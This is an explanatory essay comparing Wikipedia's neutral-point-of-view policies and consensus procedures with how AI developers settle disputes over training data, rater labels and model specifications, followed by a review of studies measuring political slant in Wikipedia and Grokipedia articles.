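# Wikipedia's neutrality procedures as a model for adjudicating AI training data, labels and behaviour rules

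## How do Wikipedia's editors and AI developers each decide what counts as neutral?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it in 2001, and volunteers now write it in more than 300 languages. Its articles receive over 15 billion views a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors disagree about politics, religion and history, so they have developed written rules on what an article may state and procedures for debating how those rules apply.

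Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a comparable job. They choose the text a model learns from, pay people to judge its answers, and write rules for how it should behave. People disagree about what is fair at each of these steps, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. Developers also use Wikipedia's articles as training text.

### Wikipedia's content policies

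English Wikipedia adopted the neutral point of view, or NPOV, as its first policy in February 2001, as Risker recounts in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026). It requires editors to represent fairly and proportionately all the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, and to keep their own bias out as far as they can. Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into two duties, one about tone and one about weight.

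Tone is the easier duty to check. An editor may not write that someone is the greatest baseball player alive, but may report that named commentators have praised him or give his batting average. An editor also may not present a fact as an opinion, for example by writing that scientists "believe" the Earth is round.

Due weight means that a view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article. Where reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions. NPOV does not aim at a middle position, so if the reliable sources on a politician are mostly critical, a neutral article will be too. The sources themselves do not have to be neutral. Johnson and colleagues point out that a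 government office is a biased source but still a very good one on that government's position.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, one of two companions to its neutrality policy, limits what editors have to weigh. Readers must be able to check that material comes from a reliable published source, and whoever adds or restores the material must show that it does. An editor who is certain of a fact must still wait until a reliable source has published it. Editors may still agree to leave out a well-sourced detail because it does not improve the article, and anyone who wants it included has to persuade them.

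Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from combining published statements to reach a conclusion that no source has reached. Requiring sources would not prevent this on its own, because a sentence can be slanted by how it joins facts even when each fact has a good citation. The policy illustrates this with two facts about the United Nations: its stated aim is to maintain peace, and there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining them with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while writing that there have been "only" 160 wars implies that it has succeeded.

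All of this depends on knowing which sources are reliable. Editors judge a source for the particular use, with stricter standards for medical claims. They keep a summary of past verdicts on the sources they argue about most, but no fixed list settles the question. The policies leave a lot to the judgement of the people who apply them. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, a study of how English Wikipedia changed, Steinsson (2023) observes that the Croatian edition has the same core rules as the English one but has lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-LGBT rhetoric.

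### Who decides on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, the editors who turn up mostly decide what counts as neutral. An edit stands until another editor changes or reverses it. If the two can't settle the disagreement through further edits, they move to the article's talk page, where anyone can read the discussion. Editors there are supposed to reach consensus by weighing arguments on their quality and basis in policy, so "I just don't like it" should carry no weight however many people say it. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, consensus doesn't mean unanimity or a majority vote. If the talk page fails, editors can bring in outsiders, for instance through a request for comment (RfC), a formal and neutrally worded invitation to the wider community. When a discussion ends without agreement, editors usually keep the earlier text, though they often remove contentious material about living people.

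In June 2026, a working group proposed a short global NPOV standard for smaller editions that had never written their own. Under the proposal, editors could not override neutrality by consensus, a rule English Wikipedia's policy also contains. The editor ToBeFree replied beneath Risker's article that consensus-building often ends up as a vote anyway, and called neutrality's exemption from consensus ironic and mostly symbolic. The objection has some force, because only editors can decide whether a given paragraph is neutral, and they decide it by consensus.

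Wikipedia's editors elect administrators, who are experienced editors with the power to block accounts, and an Arbitration Committee, which is the last resort for disputes and had fifteen members as of October 2025. Steinsson explains that both deal primarily with how editors behave and leave the content of articles to community discussion. In January 2025, for example, the committee barred eight editors from the subject of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct. Six were described as pro-Palestine and two as pro-Israel. Conduct and content cannot always be separated, however. In a 2023 case about the history of Jews in Poland, the committee confirmed that manipulating sources is misconduct, and judging that charge requires reading the sources.

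The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has legal control and can overrule editors, but it takes no part in everyday editorial decisions.

A dispute about neutrality can end in a ruling about behaviour, as it did for Wikipedia's co-founder, Sanger. In June 2026 Wikipedia banned him indefinitely after he promoted a project to change how the site represents viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) defends the ban, arguing that the draft project was permissible but his way of recruiting followers to it was not. He was accused of canvassing, which means inviting people to a discussion in a way that biases it. Sanger denies this, and told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that the site had become a "mob-rule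 anarchy". Whichever account is right, the ruling on his conduct removed him from an argument about content, and such rulings can change who is left to form the next consensus.

### How the work runs at an AI developer

An AI developer's decisions about neutrality form a longer chain, most of it out of public view.

Developers begin by gathering web pages, books, computer code and reference works. They remove duplicates and spam, filter the rest for quality, and decide how much weight to give each kind of text. At this stage they write filters and run them over billions of pages, and people rarely look at single documents. The model then learns to predict the next word in this text, and picks up whatever leanings the text has along with grammar and facts.

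The next step is annotation, which means attaching labels or preference judgements to examples. The developer writes guidelines that define each label and give sample cases, then sends the examples to annotators, also known as raters. Depending on the task, annotators either label a single answer, for example as "slanted" or "not slanted", or choose the better of two answers to the same question.

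Suppose a user asks a model whether people should have to show identification to vote. The model replies that supporters of such laws want to prevent fraud and strengthen confidence in elections, and that opponents fear the laws will turn away eligible citizens who lack the right documents. It adds that proven cases of voter impersonation are rare. The opponents' case takes up three sentences and the supporters' case one. The developer asks ten raters whether the answer is politically slanted. Six say yes and four say no.

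Adjudication is the step that turns these ten judgements into something the developer can use. The developer might take the majority's answer, record the split, pass the item to a senior reviewer, or discard it as too contentious. Raters usually work alone, and in that arrangement the six in the majority never learn why the other four disagreed.

Training on the result follows. With preference judgements, a widely used method is to fit a second model, known as a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then modelled as

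P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. The developer fits the scores to the adjudicated judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If raters tended to favour answers that suited their own politics, the scores will reflect that tendency, even on questions no rater saw. Single labels such as "slanted" can be used in training in a similar way. The developer can also use them to test finished models, where a bad label distorts the measurement but doesn't change the model.

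The model specification comes last in this order, though in practice developers draft it alongside the other work. It is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers can derive annotation guidelines from it, and they can have a model judge answers against it where they would once have paid a person.

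### Inclusion, label and rule

People along this chain may argue about a document, a label or a rule, and each kind of argument has a different counterpart on Wikipedia.

Deciding whether a document belongs in the training text is most like deciding whether a source is reliable enough to cite, though the likeness is loose. Editors judge whether a source is good enough for a particular claim, and may accept a newspaper on an election result but refuse it on a medical treatment. A filter ordinarily keeps or drops the whole page. A difference that matters more for slant is that editors summarise a partisan but accurate source in their own impartial words, which keeps its tone out of the article, whereas a model trained on that source learns to reproduce its tone as well as its content.

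The label on the voter identification answer is closer to a dispute over one passage in one article. Editors would discuss on the talk page whether the paragraph gave the opponents undue weight and, if they got stuck, perhaps take the question to a noticeboard for NPOV questions. According to Wikipedia's consensus policy, most content disputes can end in small changes to the text, without either side winning outright. An editor who found the paragraph lopsided could add two sentences on the supporters' case and perhaps satisfy everyone, whereas each of the ten raters has to choose one of two options and can't revise the answer.

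A rule, unlike a decision about a single case, applies to every later case. Adding a rule to a specification that a model should give each side of an electoral dispute the same amount of space is like amending a Wikipedia policy page. Wikipedia's community amends its policies slowly, after wide discussion, and a small group of editors cannot exempt its own articles from a policy that the broader community accepts.

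It helps to know which of these is in dispute. If the raters split six to four because the guidelines never defined "slanted", a better verdict on that one answer will do little good, because the next hundred answers will divide raters in the same way.

### Three meanings of neutral

"Slanted" is hard to define because "neutral" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and a text can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

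*Equal treatment* means discussing two parties at similar length, in a similar tone and with the same readiness to criticise. One can test it without knowing anything about the subject, by counting sentences or by swapping the parties' names in a question and comparing the answers. The voter identification answer fails the sentence count because it gives three sentences to one side and one to the other.

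Wikipedia defines neutrality as *proportion to reliable sources*. By this definition, the number of arguments on each side doesn't by itself show whether an answer is neutral. An assessor must also check how much attention good sources give to each argument, and whether they do regard impersonation as rare. If they focus on the burden to voters, the three-to-one answer may be exactly right, and an evenly divided one would create a false balance. The weakness of this approach is that a faithful summary reproduces any slant in its sources.

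*Acceptability to people on both sides* depends on how readers judge the text. A supporter and an opponent of these laws would each have to agree that the answer states their case fairly. An answer could pass this test even if it gave the two sides unequal space. It might also fail because one side resents a true statement, and a writer who wants everyone's approval can usually get closer to it by saying less.

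The six raters who saw slant may have been counting sentences, while the other four were thinking of the evidence. If so, the two groups answered different questions rather than disagreeing about the same one, and no method of counting votes will reveal that.

This confusion also occurs on Wikipedia, despite its written definition of neutrality. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a clash in November 2025 over the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was carrying out a genocide. Wales called it one of the worst entries he had seen in a long time and proposed saying that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had variously applied the term and rejected it. This angered editors who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence. One told him to show his homework and argue his position like anybody else,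 since being a founder gives him no special editorial privileges. Wales's wording reports both positions without stating their relative weight, which is close to treating them equally, whereas the editors defended the article on grounds of proportion. Both sides could quote NPOV, because the policy forbids stating seriously contested claims as fact and also forbids giving a false impression of parity.

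Acceptability also plays some part on Wikipedia, more in its procedure than in its definition of neutrality. One stated goal of a consensus discussion is to resolve the dispute while "angering as few editors as possible". That goal covers only editors, who may be a very different group from the readers of an article on voter identification.

### Where the two kinds of work differ

If Wikipedia's editors conclude next year that a paragraph on voter identification was unfair, one of them can change it and the next reader will see the new version. Correcting a label does not change a model that was trained on it. The old label's small effect on the model's internal numbers is mixed with the effects of a great many others, so the developer must train the model again for the correction to take effect. Behaviour rules are somewhat easier to change, because a developer can give a finished model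 new instructions without retraining it. But contestation, meaning a contributor's power to challenge a decision and have it reopened, is worth less when reopening the decision doesn't change the product.

Wikipedia and AI developers also rely on different kinds of people. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and choose their own topics. An article on voter identification therefore attracts people who care about the subject and are likely to be both knowledgeable and partisan, and nobody can require people with a missing viewpoint to take part. Steinsson notes that the available data show editors to be disproportionately white men from the Global North. Most annotators, by contrast, are hired and take the items assigned to them. They may know little about election law and have no reason to fight over it. Their agreement isn't binding, because the developer who wrote the guidelines can overrule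 it. But because the developer does the hiring, it can decide in advance that five of the ten raters will be supporters of voter identification laws and five will be opponents, which Wikipedia's community has never been able to do.

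## Did Wikipedia's political articles become less slanted over time?

Wikipedia's procedures are a useful model for AI developers only if they produce reasonably neutral articles. The longest series of measurements comes from the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who scored the slant of articles on US politics as they stood between 2001 and January 2011. The articles leaned Democratic on average, but much less in 2010 than in 2002. Most of the fall came before 2006, and much of it depends on one unusual year. Researchers who looked at later text measured different things, so their results can't simply be added to the series.

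### Counting partisan phrases

*Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012) measured slant in Wikipedia's political articles using an index developed for newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010). The index is based on the different names that the two parties in the US Congress often use for the same thing. During 2005, Republican members said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that prints "death tax" therefore sounds slightly more Republican, whatever its writers intended.

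To build the index, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted the two- and three-word phrases that each member of Congress used in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. They excluded phrases that newspapers almost never print, such as procedural formulas, and very common ones like "third quarter". They then kept the 1,000 phrases that best separated the parties, half of each length. They measured each member's ideology by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 two-party vote in the member's district or state.

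They then fitted a straight line for each phrase:

f = a + b × y

Here y is the member's ideology, and f is the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases. The slope b is positive for a phrase like "death tax", which members use more as their constituencies become more Republican, and negative for one like "estate tax". To score a newspaper, Gentzkow and Shapiro ran the calculation in reverse and looked for the value of y that best fits the mix of phrases in its text:

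score = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The sums run over all 1,000 phrases, and f is now the phrase's share in the newspaper. Phrases with steeper slopes get more weight, and a phrase with a slope of zero gets none. The result estimates how strongly the newspaper's constituency would have voted for Bush if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

An invented example with only two phrases shows the arithmetic. Suppose that members from places where Bush won 70% of the vote say "death tax" nine times out of ten and "estate tax" once, and that members from places where he won 30% do the opposite. The line for "death tax" then has a = −0.5 and b = 2, and the line for "estate tax" has a = 1.5 and b = −2. An article that uses "estate tax" three times and "death tax" once has shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Its score is

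[2 × (0.25 + 0.5) − 2 × (0.75 − 1.5)] / (4 + 4) = 0.375,

so it sounds like a member from a constituency where Bush won 37.5%. An article with neither phrase scores 0.5.

With the real list, a text with none of the phrases scores 0.49. Greenstein and Zhu subtracted 0.49 from every score so that zero means no measured lean, negative numbers are Democratic and positive numbers are Republican. In the invented example, subtracting 0.5 would give the article a slant of −0.125 and a bias size of 0.125, because bias size ignores direction. They also limited the influence of the nine most partisan phrases on each side, because one use of "civil rights" or "illegal immigration" could otherwise decide the score of a short article.

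The index is noisy even on the texts Gentzkow and Shapiro designed it for. Among members of Congress, its scores have a correlation of 0.61 with actual ideology, so ideology accounts for only 37% of the variation. If its newspaper scores are equally noisy, 63% of the variation among them is chance. The scores agree somewhat with readers' own ratings of newspapers, with a correlation of 0.40. Greenstein and Zhu acknowledged in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* that no such outside check existed for Wikipedia.

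### The trend from 2001 to 2011

Greenstein and Zhu began with every article that contained the word "Republican" or "Democrat" in January 2011 and removed those about other countries, which left 70,668. Only 28,382 of these, about 40%, contained any of the 1,000 phrases, and the averages cover only those articles. To follow the articles over time, they took up to ten versions of each, spaced evenly through its revisions, so a frequently edited article can appear several times in one year.

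They calculated the averages in two ways. The plain average treats every version alike. The weighted average gives more weight to articles that editors revised often that year. Editors tend to revise the articles that people read, so the weighted average is closer to what a typical reader would have seen.

| Year | Mean slant | Bias size | Weighted slant | Weighted bias size | Versions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
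| 2001 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 290 |
| 2002 | −0.53 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.17 | 3,276 |
| 2003 | −0.18 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 960 |
| 2004 | −0.23 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 4,571 |
| 2005 | −0.10 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 9,733 |
| 2006 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 28,521 |
| 2007 | −0.12 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 37,465 |
| 2008 | −0.10 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 42,552 |
| 2009 | −0.08 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 46,139 |
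| 2010 | −0.07 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 51,210 |
| January 2011 | −0.10 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 13,272 |

Average slant fell from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 in 2010. Three-quarters of that fall happened between 2002 and 2003, and the average barely moved from 2005 onwards. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that newer articles with a different lean reduced the slant more than revision did.

The 2002 average of −0.53 looks strange. When Greenstein and Zhu later scored several thousand articles with nearly the same method, the most Democratic one scored −0.61. An average of −0.53 therefore means that most of the 2002 versions were close to that extreme. Their scores were also less spread out than in any later year before 2011, with a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.33 in 2003 and 0.27 in 2010. Early contributors may really have leaned that far. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012),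 Greenstein suggested that many were college students with fast campus connections, or that a group of opinionated Democrats happened to arrive first.

But a few phrases repeated across many similar pages would produce the same pattern. Gentzkow and Shapiro had this problem with newspapers. They excluded the *Chicago Defender* because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely due to the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans. The phrase also appears in plain descriptions of a town's population.

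The weighted figures show a smaller change. Slant among the more heavily revised articles was −0.15 in 2002 and −0.03 in 2003, then settled at around −0.05. Their bias size doubled after 2003, from 0.07 to about 0.15. By this index, the most heavily edited articles did not become more neutral during most of the period, though they were closer to neutral than the rest throughout.

Whether a lean of −0.07 is large depends on the comparison. Greenstein and Zhu describe the average for 2010 as close to a middle point, but also liken it to newspapers with a strong Democratic slant, such as the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Both can be true, because a newspaper uses the phrases thousands of times a year, so its score averages out and newspapers' scores lie close together. A gap that is trivial between two short articles is therefore substantial between two newspapers.

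The mean can also be near zero while individual articles are slanted, so a reader in 2010 could easily have found an article that leaned noticeably to either side. In January 2011, articles on civil rights averaged −0.16 and those on trade 0.06, with wide variation within each group.

### What the phrases miss

Of the 28,382 articles that Greenstein and Zhu could score in January 2011, 40.6% contained exactly one use of one phrase. Such an article can hardly score as neutral. In the two-phrase example, an article that never uses "death tax" scores −0.25, the most Democratic score possible, whether it uses "estate tax" once or twenty times.

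This inflates bias size in short articles. Suppose a writer with no political leaning tosses a coin each time to choose between the two terms. The bias size is always 0.25 if the article contains one phrase, but averages 0.125 with two phrases and about 0.09 with four. Heavily revised articles also tend to be longer, so this effect could explain part of the gap between the weighted and unweighted columns. The mean slant is less affected, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel out.

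*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) describes a related problem in research on congressional speech. When speakers can choose among a huge number of phrases and each uses only a few, two groups will seem to talk differently by chance alone. Gentzkow and his colleagues call the resulting error in standard methods severe, and developed a new estimator to correct it.

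Articles with none of the phrases may be neutral, or the index may have nothing to measure in them. Greenstein told Kellogg Insight that follow-up work supported the view that they are neutral. If they are, the 42,286 articles left out of the averages should count as zeros. The mean slant for January 2011 would then shrink from −0.09, counting each measurable article once, to about −0.04.

The list of phrases is also out of date. Greenstein's examples of partisan language in that interview included "Obamacare" and "death panels", which entered politics after 2005 and so cannot be on a list from that year's Congress. An article can therefore lean heavily to one side in current language and still score zero. Old phrases can also lose their partisan meaning, which would push the average towards zero even if editors changed nothing. The list's age is a weak explanation for the drop between 2002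 and 2005, when the vocabulary was nearly up to date, but it is a serious obstacle to using the list on an article from 2026.

Finally, some of the phrases show a text's subject rather than its attitude. "Rosa Parks" is on the Democratic side of the list and "Saddam Hussein" is on the Republican side. This makes some sense for a newspaper, because editors choose which stories to run, and that choice can be partisan. But an encyclopedia has to cover both people, and its article on Rosa Parks has to use her name.

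### The comparison with Britannica

Comparing two articles about the same subject can remove the effect of the subject. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, found 3,918 US political topics that both Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* covered, and scored the versions of both encyclopedias' articles from June 8, 2012. Britannica hires experts, who agree on the text with its editors.

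Wikipedia's articles had a mean slant of −0.06 and Britannica's −0.02. Mean bias size was 0.14 for Wikipedia and 0.07 for Britannica. On most topics the difference in slant was too small to distinguish from chance, but articles about government, the largest group, averaged −0.14 in Wikipedia and −0.05 in Britannica. Greenstein and Zhu also had a copy editor pick out the 638 phrases that have a natural substitute (such as "death tax", but not "Saddam Hussein"). They repeated the analysis with only those phrases and got similar results.

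Much of the difference comes from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more chances to include one of the partisan phrases. About 73% of Wikipedia's articles contained at least one, compared with 34% of Britannica's, and the rest scored zero. Dividing the average bias sizes by these shares gives roughly 0.19 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Britannica among articles with at least one phrase. Britannica's apparent advantage therefore depends heavily on whether articles without partisan phrases are neutral or just short. When Greenstein and Zhu adjusted for length, the gap in bias size fell from 0.074 to 0.023.

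They also divided the size of each article's bias by its word count, and by that measure Wikipedia was less biased. But dividing by word count makes whichever encyclopedia has longer articles look less biased, because the score already reflects the mix of phrases and doesn't grow with the length of the text. No article in either encyclopedia scored beyond 0.62 in either direction, though one used the phrases 342 times.

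Among Wikipedia articles of similar length, those with twice as many revisions had a bias size about 0.01 smaller. Articles twice as long had a bias size about 0.02 larger. The most heavily revised articles were statistically hard to tell apart from Britannica's. But the average article in the sample had gone through 1,924 revisions, and Greenstein and Zhu judged that this was not enough to remove its bias. All of these figures come from a single day, so they can't show that the revisions caused the smaller bias.

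### Sentiment in the Wikipedia of 2022

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, examined a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2022. Rozado collected 1,628 politically loaded terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations. He took most of them from existing lists to avoid picking terms that suited a conclusion. For each term, he drew up to 200 paragraphs that mentioned it from anywhere in the encyclopedia. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo labelled each mention as positive, neutral or negative, and Rozado converted these labels to 1, 0 and −1 and averaged them.

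The names of right-leaning public figures appeared in more negative contexts than those of left-leaning figures, a tendency Rozado calls mild to moderate. It held for US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for the prime ministers of several Western countries. When he had the model label emotions, it found anger and disgust more often around the names of right-leaning figures, and joy more often around those of left-leaning figures.

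Rozado found no meaningful difference between left and right for British MPs or American think tanks. He suggests that British politics may be less polarised, that some MPs share names with people outside politics, and that think tanks provoke weaker feelings than the news media do. These results count against the simplest explanation of his other findings, that Wikipedia's editors treat the right more harshly in every context.

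They also give a little evidence that the labelling model had no political lean of its own. Rozado checked it on words with an obvious charge, such as "compassion" and "Joseph Goebbels", but a model could pass that test and still rate a Republican senator more negatively than a Democratic one. If gpt-3.5-turbo rated conservatives in general more negatively, it should have done the same to Conservative MPs, unless it had too little information about most of them.

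Rozado then asked whether the same associations appear in OpenAI's products. He used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. He trained one set on Wikipedia alone, obtained another from OpenAI, and measured how close the political names were to positive and negative words in each. The two sets of measurements were mildly to moderately correlated. He thinks it most likely that Wikipedia's text influenced OpenAI's models, since OpenAI had trained earlier models on Wikipedia and its models could hardly have influenced Wikipedia's text in 2022.

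The correlation is weak support for that claim. Newspapers, books and websites describe the same politicians, often in the same tone, and OpenAI trains on those as well. Rozado concedes that some hidden factor could have shaped both Wikipedia and the models. A better test would compare two models trained on the same text, except with Wikipedia removed for one of them. Rozado also mentions a finding that weakens his argument. Models trained only to predict text show no strong ideology on political questionnaires, and a clear one appears after developers train them further on human feedback. If that is right, the labels used in that further training may affect a model's politics more than Wikipedia does, though Rozado notes that a model's politics are hard to measure before that stage.

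### Unequal sentiment and due weight

Rozado concludes that Wikipedia does not fully follow its neutral point of view (NPOV) policy. His evidence is inconclusive, because articles can meet both of the policy's requirements, impartial tone and due weight, without showing equal sentiment.

If a court convicts a senator of taking bribes, a paragraph that reports the conviction in neutral language is still bad news about the senator, and gpt-3.5-turbo would probably label it as negative. It would give the same label to a paragraph in which an editor had called the senator a disgrace. The first paragraph breaks no rule and the second breaks the rule on tone, but both count as −1 in the average.

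Rozado anticipates one version of this objection, that politicians on the right may express more negative emotions, which Wikipedia then reports. He replies that the psychological evidence for such a difference is disputed, and that he told the model to judge how the text treats the person, not what the person says. That instruction deals with angry quotations but not with scandals, lost court cases or critical reviews of someone's record, which are about the person and may be more common for one party than the other in any given period.

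A researcher would have to compare Wikipedia with its sources to show a breach of due weight. Rozado's averages could come from articles that are harsher on politicians than good sources are, which would break the rule, or from articles that are only as critical as those sources, which would not. The phrase index doesn't make this comparison either, because Gentzkow and Shapiro designed it to compare newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting. An article that uses Democratic and Republican phrases equally may still misrepresent what reliable sources say.

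Rozado's results are still informative if neutrality means "equal treatment". They show that a reader, or a model in training, will on average see names from the American right in less flattering contexts. A developer may care about that even if every editor followed the rules.

### Language models as judges of neutrality

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) came closer to testing NPOV itself. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, xAI's language model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In March 2026, Vlahos and colleagues collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. They gave four language models a definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's policy and had them rate each article on a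 five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

All four models, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles as neutral more often than Grokipedia's:

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35% | 15% |
| Grok | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 90% | 84% |

The bias ratings depend more on which AI model judges the articles than on which encyclopedia they come from. Claude rated most of Wikipedia's articles on politicians as biased, while DeepSeek rated nine in ten as fine. All four models gave the same rating in only 24% of cases, although they seldom disagreed about the direction of a bias.

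Vlahos and colleagues looked for a political pattern by matching each politician with experts' ratings of their party. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support equality for gay and transgender people, and to those from parties open to immigration. The first effect was larger, at 0.077 of a point on the five-point scale for each standard deviation in the party's position. Wikipedia showed no significant lean for or against parties of the economic right. Grokipedia favoured them, by 0.221 of a point, and was less favourable to socially liberal politicians. Party positions and the identity of the judge together accounted for about 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings and 22% in Grokipedia's.

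The definition of neutrality in the prompt came from Wikipedia, which may have given Wikipedia an advantage. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the prompt's wording does not seem to have had much effect. The models' training is a bigger concern. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so the models may have learned to treat its style as neutral even without the definition. Comparing the models' ratings with those of human readers could help to settle this, but Vlahos and colleagues had not yet done so.

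The models also read each article without its sources, so this method checks NPOV's duty on tone much better than its duty on weight. They could detect a loaded adjective or a contested claim stated as fact, but had to rely on what they had learned in training to assess whether a politician's critics got more space than the sources justify.

### Comparing different years

Studies found some lean towards the left or towards social liberalism in English Wikipedia text from 2011 and 2012 (Greenstein and Zhu), 2022 (Rozado) and 2026 (Vlahos and colleagues). They do not establish whether the lean grew or shrank, because their measures have no common unit. The first scored partisan phrases in US articles at −0.10, the second averaged sentiment towards 1,628 names, and the third rated government ministers from dozens of countries.

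Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a researcher could track slant consistently by having the same judges rate a fixed set of articles as they stood in each year. The judges would also need the sources from each year to help judge why an article changed. An article that became more critical of a politician between 2012 and 2022 may have picked up its editors' opinions, or it may have followed a change in press coverage, as Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires.

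## What reduced the slant: revision, new articles or departing editors?

Several processes could have moved the average slant of Wikipedia's political articles towards zero between 2002 and 2010. Editors may have corrected slanted articles or written new ones that leaned less. They may also have moderated their views or left. An AI developer who wants to borrow Wikipedia's procedures needs to know which of these happened, because a developer can copy a system of dispute and revision but not the addition of many new articles.

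Greenstein and Zhu's data suggest that the slant fell mainly because of new articles. The departure of editors probably explains a different change, in how Wikipedia treats fringe views. That change continued long after the slant index had levelled off, and some critics regard it as a loss of neutrality.

### Revision

Many Wikipedia editors believe that articles improve as more people examine them. Programmers call this idea Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and state it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Greenstein and Zhu tested it on 237,989 versions of political articles. They used a regression to estimate how the size of an article's bias varied with one feature while holding others fixed, including the article's topic, the year it began, the year of the version and the number of partisan phrases.

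Articles with 329 more contributors (one standard deviation) had 18% less bias, but those with 816 more revisions (also one standard deviation) had 12% more. Greenstein and Zhu take the second result as a sign of edit wars, in which rival editors keep undoing each other's changes. Articles seem to benefit from new contributors but not from more revisions by the same people.

New contributors also add revisions, so the 18% overstates how much they reduce bias. The average version had 121 contributors and 282 revisions, or about 2.3 revisions per contributor. If 329 extra contributors each made 2.3 revisions, the two estimates together would imply about 9% less bias. An article with the average bias size of 2010 would go from 0.21 to 0.19.

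Greenstein and Zhu also expected articles to be more neutral when many people shared the editing than when a few people did most of it. They measured how concentrated the editing was with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each contributor's share of the edits. It equals 1 if one person made every edit and approaches 0 if many people made a few each. Contrary to their expectation, articles whose editing was one standard deviation more dispersed tended to be 6% more biased. However, the index doesn't measure editors' politics, so a hundred editors who disagree can produce the same value as a hundred who think alike.

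All these figures compare different articles, so they don't show that extra contributors caused the smaller bias. Famous subjects attract more editors and also have more good sources. The chance bias of short articles is also a problem here, because the regression assumes that each extra phrase changes bias by the same percentage, whereas the chance effect shrinks sharply from one phrase to two and only slightly from twenty to twenty-one.

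Following individual articles is a more direct test. Greenstein and Zhu could measure the slant of 12,902 articles in both the first and the last version they observed. Only 1,193 of these, about 9%, switched from one side to the other, and four moved by more than 1.0. But counting switches misses articles that became much less slanted without changing sides, such as one that goes from −0.5 to −0.1.

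The average slant of articles started in 2002 went from −0.53 in their first year to −0.29 in their ninth. The comparison is rough because the set of articles differs from one age to the next, but revision may have meaningfully reduced the slant of this group, which was the most slanted.

Most articles had little chance of correction. About 3.3% of them received half of all revisions, and 14.5% received 80%. The least edited 27% received 1%, an average of about nine revisions each since their creation.

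### New articles

Articles started in 2003 had an average slant of −0.17 in their first year, much closer to zero than those started in 2002. From 2004 onwards, each year's new articles averaged between −0.03 and −0.05, and they were so numerous that they soon outweighed the old ones.

A small example shows how this can bring an average to zero without improving a single article. Suppose an encyclopedia has ten articles that each score −0.4. Its editors add twenty new ones that each score 0.2, and never touch the old ones. The mean slant is now

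(10 × −0.4 + 20 × 0.2) / 30 = 0.

The average size of the bias has also fallen, from 0.4 to 0.27, because the new articles are less slanted than the old ones, though every article is still slanted.

This also works if the new articles lean equally towards both parties. If the editors add forty articles instead, half at −0.2 and half at 0.2, the mean slant becomes −0.08 and the mean bias size 0.24. That is close to what happened on Wikipedia. Greenstein and Zhu describe the later articles as having an opposite point of view from the earlier ones, but by their own figures each year's new articles still leaned very slightly Democratic on average. The individual articles had a bias size of 0.19 or 0.20, so they must have leaned both ways almost equally.

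Revision did little to reduce the bias of existing articles. Articles from 2005 had an average bias size of 0.19 in both their first and sixth years. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that Wikipedia achieved something close to neutrality across its articles, "but not necessarily within them".

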